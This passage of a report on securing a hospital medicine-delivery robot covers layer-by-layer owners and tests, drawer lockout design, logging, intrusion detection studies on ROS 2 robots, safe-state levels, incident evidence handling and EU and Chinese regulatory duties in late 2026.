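|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical host | Hospital facilities manager decides who may open the robot | Lock the service ports; fit a wired stop button | Check seals weekly; sound an alarm when a cover opens | Remove the robot from service and inspect its boards |
| Firmware | Maker's firmware lead approves each release | Use secure boot, signed updates and a separate key for the safety controller | Record software versions and failed signature checks | Keep the motors off and load the protected backup |
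| Middleware (ROS 2) | Maker's software lead approves each program's permissions | Enforce DDS Security; let only the navigation program send speed commands | Report unknown programs and unexpected subscribers | Enter a restricted mode and replace the affected keys |
| Networks | Hospital network manager approves each connection | Give the robots their own network; authenticate door and lift requests | Compare traffic with the approved list | Bring the robot to a safe state, then block the connection |
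| Human-robot interface | Chief pharmacist decides who may open the drawers | Require a badge and a code for drawers, but no login for the stop button | Record every opening and failed attempt | Cancel the badge and count the medicines |
| AI model | Maker's AI lead approves models and training data | Accept only listed tasks; check packages by barcode; run an action filter | Record rejected packages and blocked movements | Lower the load, fold the arm and deliver without it |
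| Cloud service | Maker's cloud lead decides what each account may do | Check on the server that each user may control the robot in question | Report any account that contacts an unusual number of robots | Suspend the account and manage the robots locally |

The barcode check compares each package with the delivery order, because the action filter checks only how the arm moves.

Each owner also needs tests that can fail. A maker should run them on spare robots, away from patients.

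| Layer | Test of protection | Test of detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| Physical host | Try to reach a service port without the key | Open a cover and time the alarm |
| Firmware | Offer the robot an altered release and an outdated one | Confirm that it records both and can start from the backup |
| Middleware (ROS 2) | Have the camera program request permission to send speed commands | Add an unapproved subscriber and time the change of mode |
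| Networks | Try to reach the robot from the guest Wi-Fi | Add an unfamiliar device; confirm that the robot is safe before the block begins |
| Human-robot interface | Try a cancelled badge; press the stop button without a badge | Remove a dummy package and see whether the records show who took it |
| AI model | Show misleading signs; propose a movement that is too fast | Confirm that the alarm sounds and the arm folds without dropping its load |
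| Cloud service | Use one hospital's account to try to move another hospital's robot | Confirm that the attempt raises an alarm and that deliveries continue after the account is suspended |

The connections between rows need owners too. The hospital's network manager is responsible for the link to the lifts, and the maker's cloud lead for the link between the cloud and the robots. The purchase contract should name both roles.

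### A lockout that strands a nurse

The hospital's IT policy locks an account after five wrong codes. The same rule on Carrier would make its drawers harder to break into. But a nurse in a hurry could mistype the code five times while a patient waits for the medicine inside, and a prankster could lock out a whole ward.

Carrier therefore slows down repeated attempts instead of blocking them. After five wrong codes, the drawer accepts one attempt every 30 seconds, which is a short delay for the nurse. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a thief with a stolen badge would need about 5,000 attempts on average and would have to stand beside the robot for nearly 42 hours.

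Even a half-minute delay may be too long, and waiting doesn't help if the reader is broken. The ward therefore keeps a mechanical key, which works without power or a network, in a sealed box. Opening the box alerts the pharmacy, and a pharmacist then counts the drawer's contents.

A thief can also break the seal, so the hospital accepts some extra risk of theft in return for access. It can reduce that risk by having a person carry the most dangerous drugs. It should also keep emergency medicines on each ward, so no patient's life depends on opening a robot's drawer.

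### Which logs to keep

Detection and investigation both depend on records. For Puccetti, Nardi and colleagues (2024), in *ROSPaCe*, the researchers attacked a ROS 2 system and recorded its operating system, its network and its ROS 2 services as a single time series. Those are sensible categories for Carrier, which also needs records of its movements and deliveries:

- **Operating system:** logins, program starts, processor load, software versions and failed signature checks.
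- **Network:** connections, unfamiliar devices, traffic volumes, delays and lost messages.
- **ROS 2:** running programs, publishers and subscribers for each topic, permission failures and changes of mode.
- **Movement:** commanded and measured speed, position, safety stops and movements that the action filter blocked.
- **Deliveries:** drawer openings, door and lift requests, and the account that ordered each trip.

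The clocks in the robot, cloud and lifts must agree, or investigators won't be able to put events in order. Carrier should also copy its logs to another computer within seconds, because an intruder who controls the robot can erase anything stored on it. Haskard and colleagues suggest research into hardware circuits that send a robot's data to a monitoring service. Such a circuit could keep sending data even if an intruder controlled the main computer.

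Limited storage is rarely a good reason to keep fewer records. If Carrier sends 50 speed commands a second and each record takes 100 bytes, a full day of records takes 432 million bytes and fits on a cheap memory card. Video takes far more space and shows patients, so Carrier holds only the last 30 seconds of images and saves them when an alarm sounds. Its delivery log uses order numbers instead of patients' names.

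### Detection on the robot

Cynerio concluded that TUG robots probably could not run the security software that a hospital installs on its other computers. A hospital can't add this kind of detection later, so Carrier's maker has to build it in. The maker can limit how much of the work the robot does. *Risk-Aware Intrusion Detection via Attack Dependency Modeling in Home Robots* proposes a lightweight detector on the robot for quick reactions and a more powerful computer elsewhere for deeper analysis of logs and traffic.

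*Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2* (Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz, 2024) describes the most relevant test on a real robot. RIPS watches which programs publish and subscribe to each topic, inspects selected messages, and changes the robot's mode when a rule is broken. In the test, RIPS ran on a laptop connected to a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, which was acting as a receptionist. The receptionist system had more than 56 ROS 2 nodes and 213 topics.

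In one experiment, an unauthorised program subscribed to the camera topic. RIPS detected that the topic had more than its normal four subscribers and switched the camera off. The program received about 6 frames on average, or 0.2 seconds of video, when RIPS checked every 0.1 seconds, and 24 frames when it checked every 0.5 seconds.

In another, a video-recording program became malicious and tried to send the robot into a forbidden area. RIPS took 0.83 seconds on average to respond, and a TIAGo at full speed could travel 1.25 metres in that time. Carrier would travel 1 metre, so it relies on its safety controller to prevent collisions.

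In the third experiment, a message contained hidden malicious code. RIPS reacted in 0.15 seconds when it monitored only that message's topic. When it monitored nearly all topics, the median rose to 1.1 seconds and the reported average to 3.8 seconds. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues say that the robot would travel less than 3 metres in the worst case, but at full speed it would travel 5.7 metres in 3.8 seconds. The average may be a misprint, because the reported spread is too large for ten delays with that average.

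Reading every topic can also slow the robot's software. In one case, the whole application slowed down as soon as RIPS subscribed to a stream of three-dimensional camera data. Carrier's monitor should therefore always track what is connected to each topic, but read the contents of only important, low-volume topics such as speed commands.

The experiments show that a ROS 2 robot can respond to an intrusion in about a second. They are weaker evidence of how many intrusions RIPS would catch, because its developers wrote the rules for attacks they had designed. An intruder who took over one of the four approved camera subscribers would not change the number of subscribers. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues do not report a long trial that measured false alarms.

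A detector that checks each of 12 robots once a minute with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 173 false alarms a day, and hospital staff would soon ignore it. Testing a detector is difficult partly because good data is scarce. *Securing Swarms* (2025) attributes the limited research on intrusion detection in ROS 2 to the small number of ROS intrusion datasets.

### Detection on the network

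Even without help from the robot's maker, a hospital can monitor its network and check from outside that its robots are not visible on the internet. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites an Alias Robotics count of more than 643 publicly reachable DDS services in 34 countries.

*Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of network monitoring on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that received 50 speed commands a second over Wi-Fi. One attack forced the robot off the Wi-Fi. The robot could then report nothing over its own connection, but a separate radio monitor detected the attack at once. Carrier's hospital needs at least one monitor that doesn't depend on the network under attack.

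Two other attacks flooded the robot with traffic, which raised the variation in message delay from less than 1 millisecond to between 3 and 10 milliseconds. Simple alarms based on traffic volume and connection counts detected the floods.

Forged commands were harder to detect because they barely changed the ordinary network measurements. To detect them, Gonzales and colleagues had the sender randomly vary the time between commands. Intercepting and altering the commands disturbs this timing, so the robot checks the statistical distribution of the gaps. They report that this method detected the forged commands with complete accuracy.

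The method has two problems for a robot like Carrier. Each check uses the last 250 commands, which take 5 seconds to arrive, and Carrier can travel 6 metres in that time. The random variation in the gaps between commands is also as large as the average gap of 20 milliseconds. Under the paper's distribution, about one gap in six would be negative, so the working system must have differed from the formula. With DDS Security's authentication codes, Carrier can reject a forged command before acting on it, so it uses them and treats timing as a secondary warning.

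Data from the robot can be false too. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), forged reports of a robot's condition passed four detectors in 87% to 100% of trials. Carrier's monitoring system therefore compares the robot's reported position with the hospital's door and lift records, which come from other computers.

### Physical signs of an attack

The tests by Gonzales and colleagues also show what staff might see. When the TurtleBot3 lost its connection, it veered off its planned path. One flood of traffic made it turn late and too widely, and the other made it stop repeatedly during a journey.

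Carrier's staff should also report a robot that calls a lift without a delivery, opens a drawer in the wrong place or moves while its screen shows that it is parked. Any of these may have an innocent cause, such as weak Wi-Fi or a worn wheel, but a nurse doesn't need to know the cause before reporting it. The instructions on the robot's body are to press the stop button, keep clear, call the printed number and avoid restarting the robot, because a restart may destroy evidence and let it move again.

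### Choosing a safe state

Carrier's wheels and arm have brakes, so it can usually stop where it is. But it shouldn't block the doorway of an operating theatre, and the hospital shouldn't lose its whole delivery service over one suspicious login.

*Towards a Robotic Intrusion Prevention System* (Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues, 2024) suggests linking alert levels to reduced modes of operation. The researchers tested the idea on a TIAGo robot crossing a room. At the first alert, the robot switched off its camera and planned a new route around a high-security area. At a higher alert level, it also stopped accepting movement commands. When the alert ended, it took the shorter route again. The researchers triggered the alerts themselves, so the trial tested the robot's response but not the detection of intrusions.

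Carrier has three such levels. At the first, it folds its arm, sends no images and slows to 0.3 metres per second. At the second, it rejects network commands, stops using doors and lifts, and drives to the nearest marked parking place. At the third, it brakes immediately and cuts power to the motors.

The choice between the second and third levels depends on which parts of the robot the hospital can still trust. A stolen cloud account doesn't affect the navigation program, so Carrier can park itself. If the navigation program or safety controller may be compromised, the robot has to stop at once, even in a doorway. Staff can then pull a mechanical lever to release the wheels and push the robot aside. If it stops in a lift, they hold the doors open and push it out the same way.

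An attacker may trigger alarms on purpose to stop deliveries, so although a robot can raise its own alert level automatically, only the duty manager can decide to stop all 12. Porters carry the medicines while the robots are stopped, so the controls reduce the extortion threat's impact as well as its likelihood. The hospital should practise switching to porters at least once a year.

Lowering the level needs more care than raising it. Martín and colleagues propose that, by default, the system can tighten restrictions automatically but only a person can relax them. A designer can exempt minor levels. For example, Carrier's first level ends automatically after ten quiet minutes because poor Wi-Fi alone may trigger it.

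### Preserving evidence and returning to service

Staff first move people away from the robot and make sure that nobody is waiting for the medicine inside. Once the robot is in a safe state, the network manager blocks its connections. The investigation then has five steps:

1. Keep the main computer running if possible. Its memory may contain traces of the intruder that disappear when the power goes off. Carrier has separate power circuits for this purpose, so staff can cut the motors and leave the computer on.
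2. Copy the memory and storage, calculate a hash of each copy, and record who handles them. The hash will show whether anyone has changed a copy.
3. Save the cloud, door, lift and drawer records before the systems overwrite them. Record the versions of the AI model, calibration files and permission lists as well as the firmware.
4. Look for signs of the same intruder on the other 11 robots. Any robot that shares a key or an account with the first is suspect.
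5. Remove the cause. If an intruder came in through a missing authorisation check, reinstalling the robot's software won't keep them out.

The hospital will want its robot back quickly, which puts pressure on the investigation. A spare robot helps, as long as it doesn't have the same flaw.

Before Carrier returns to service, the maker reinstalls signed software, replaces the keys and fixes the flaw. A technician then tests the stop button, stopping distance, scanner, drawers and action filter. These tests are needed even after a purely digital attack, because an intruder may have changed a speed limit or a calibration table. One robot makes supervised trips at low speed before the others resume work. The network manager and the person responsible for safety must both approve the return, because removing an intruder doesn't guarantee that the robot will brake in time.

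### Legal duties at the end of 2026

Carrier's maker is selling the robot to a hospital in the European Union in December 2026 and hopes to sell it in China later. The dates below come from the EU regulations as adopted. Amendments can change them, so the maker should check the current consolidated texts.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach Carrier? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply; most others start on 11 December 2027 | Yes, unless Carrier is a medical device |
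| EU Machinery Regulation | Starts on 20 January 2027; the older Machinery Directive applies until then | Yes, for robots placed on the market from that date |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published standard for industrial robots | No, because Carrier works in a hospital among the public |
| IEC 62443 | Published standards for industrial automation security | Only if a contract or the maker's own policy requires it |
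| GB/T 45502-2025 | Published Chinese standard for the information security of service robots | Not in the EU; relevant to sales in China, but voluntary |

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements, along with the maker's cloud service if the product needs it for one of its functions, as Carrier does. Devices covered by the EU's medical device rules are exempt. Carrier only transports medicines, so it probably isn't a medical device, but that could change if the maker sold it as a machine for giving medicines to patients.

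Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty also covers products already on the market by that date. It would not have applied to the TUG flaws as CISA described them, because nobody was known to be exploiting them.

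From 11 December 2027, new products must meet the Act's security requirements, which include protection from unauthorised access. The maker must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. A hospital that buys Carrier in 2026 doesn't automatically get these protections, so it should write a support period into its contract.

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, deals with safety. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and the maker must protect safety-related software and data from corruption. The machine must also record changes to its safety software, and these records must remain available for five years. These rules would cover altered firmware in Carrier's safety controller but not an intruder who only watched patients through the camera, although the hospital might then have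 to report a breach under EU data protection law.

ISO 10218:2025 covers cybersecurity where it affects the safety of industrial robots, but it excludes healthcare and service robots that the public can approach. The supplier of Carrier's arm may have certified it to this standard for factory use. That certificate would be weak evidence of the finished robot's safety, because the finished robot adds wheels, drawers and a VLA model. Martín and colleagues point to ISO 13482:2014, a safety standard for personal care robots. It is a closer match, but it was not written for medicine deliveries.

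IEC 62443 is voluntary, but the hospital can require two parts of it in its contract, along with the tests in the grid. Part 4-1 covers how a maker develops secure products, and part 4-2 covers the security functions of components. Compliance with both parts would not by itself prove that Carrier meets the Cyber Resilience Act, and a certificate for one component would not cover the cloud service.

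GB/T 45502-2025 is a Chinese national standard for service robots, so it fits Carrier better than ISO 10218 does. The "GB/T" prefix means the standard is recommended, and it becomes binding only if a law or contract refers to it. However, a Chinese hospital may well ask for it when choosing a supplier.
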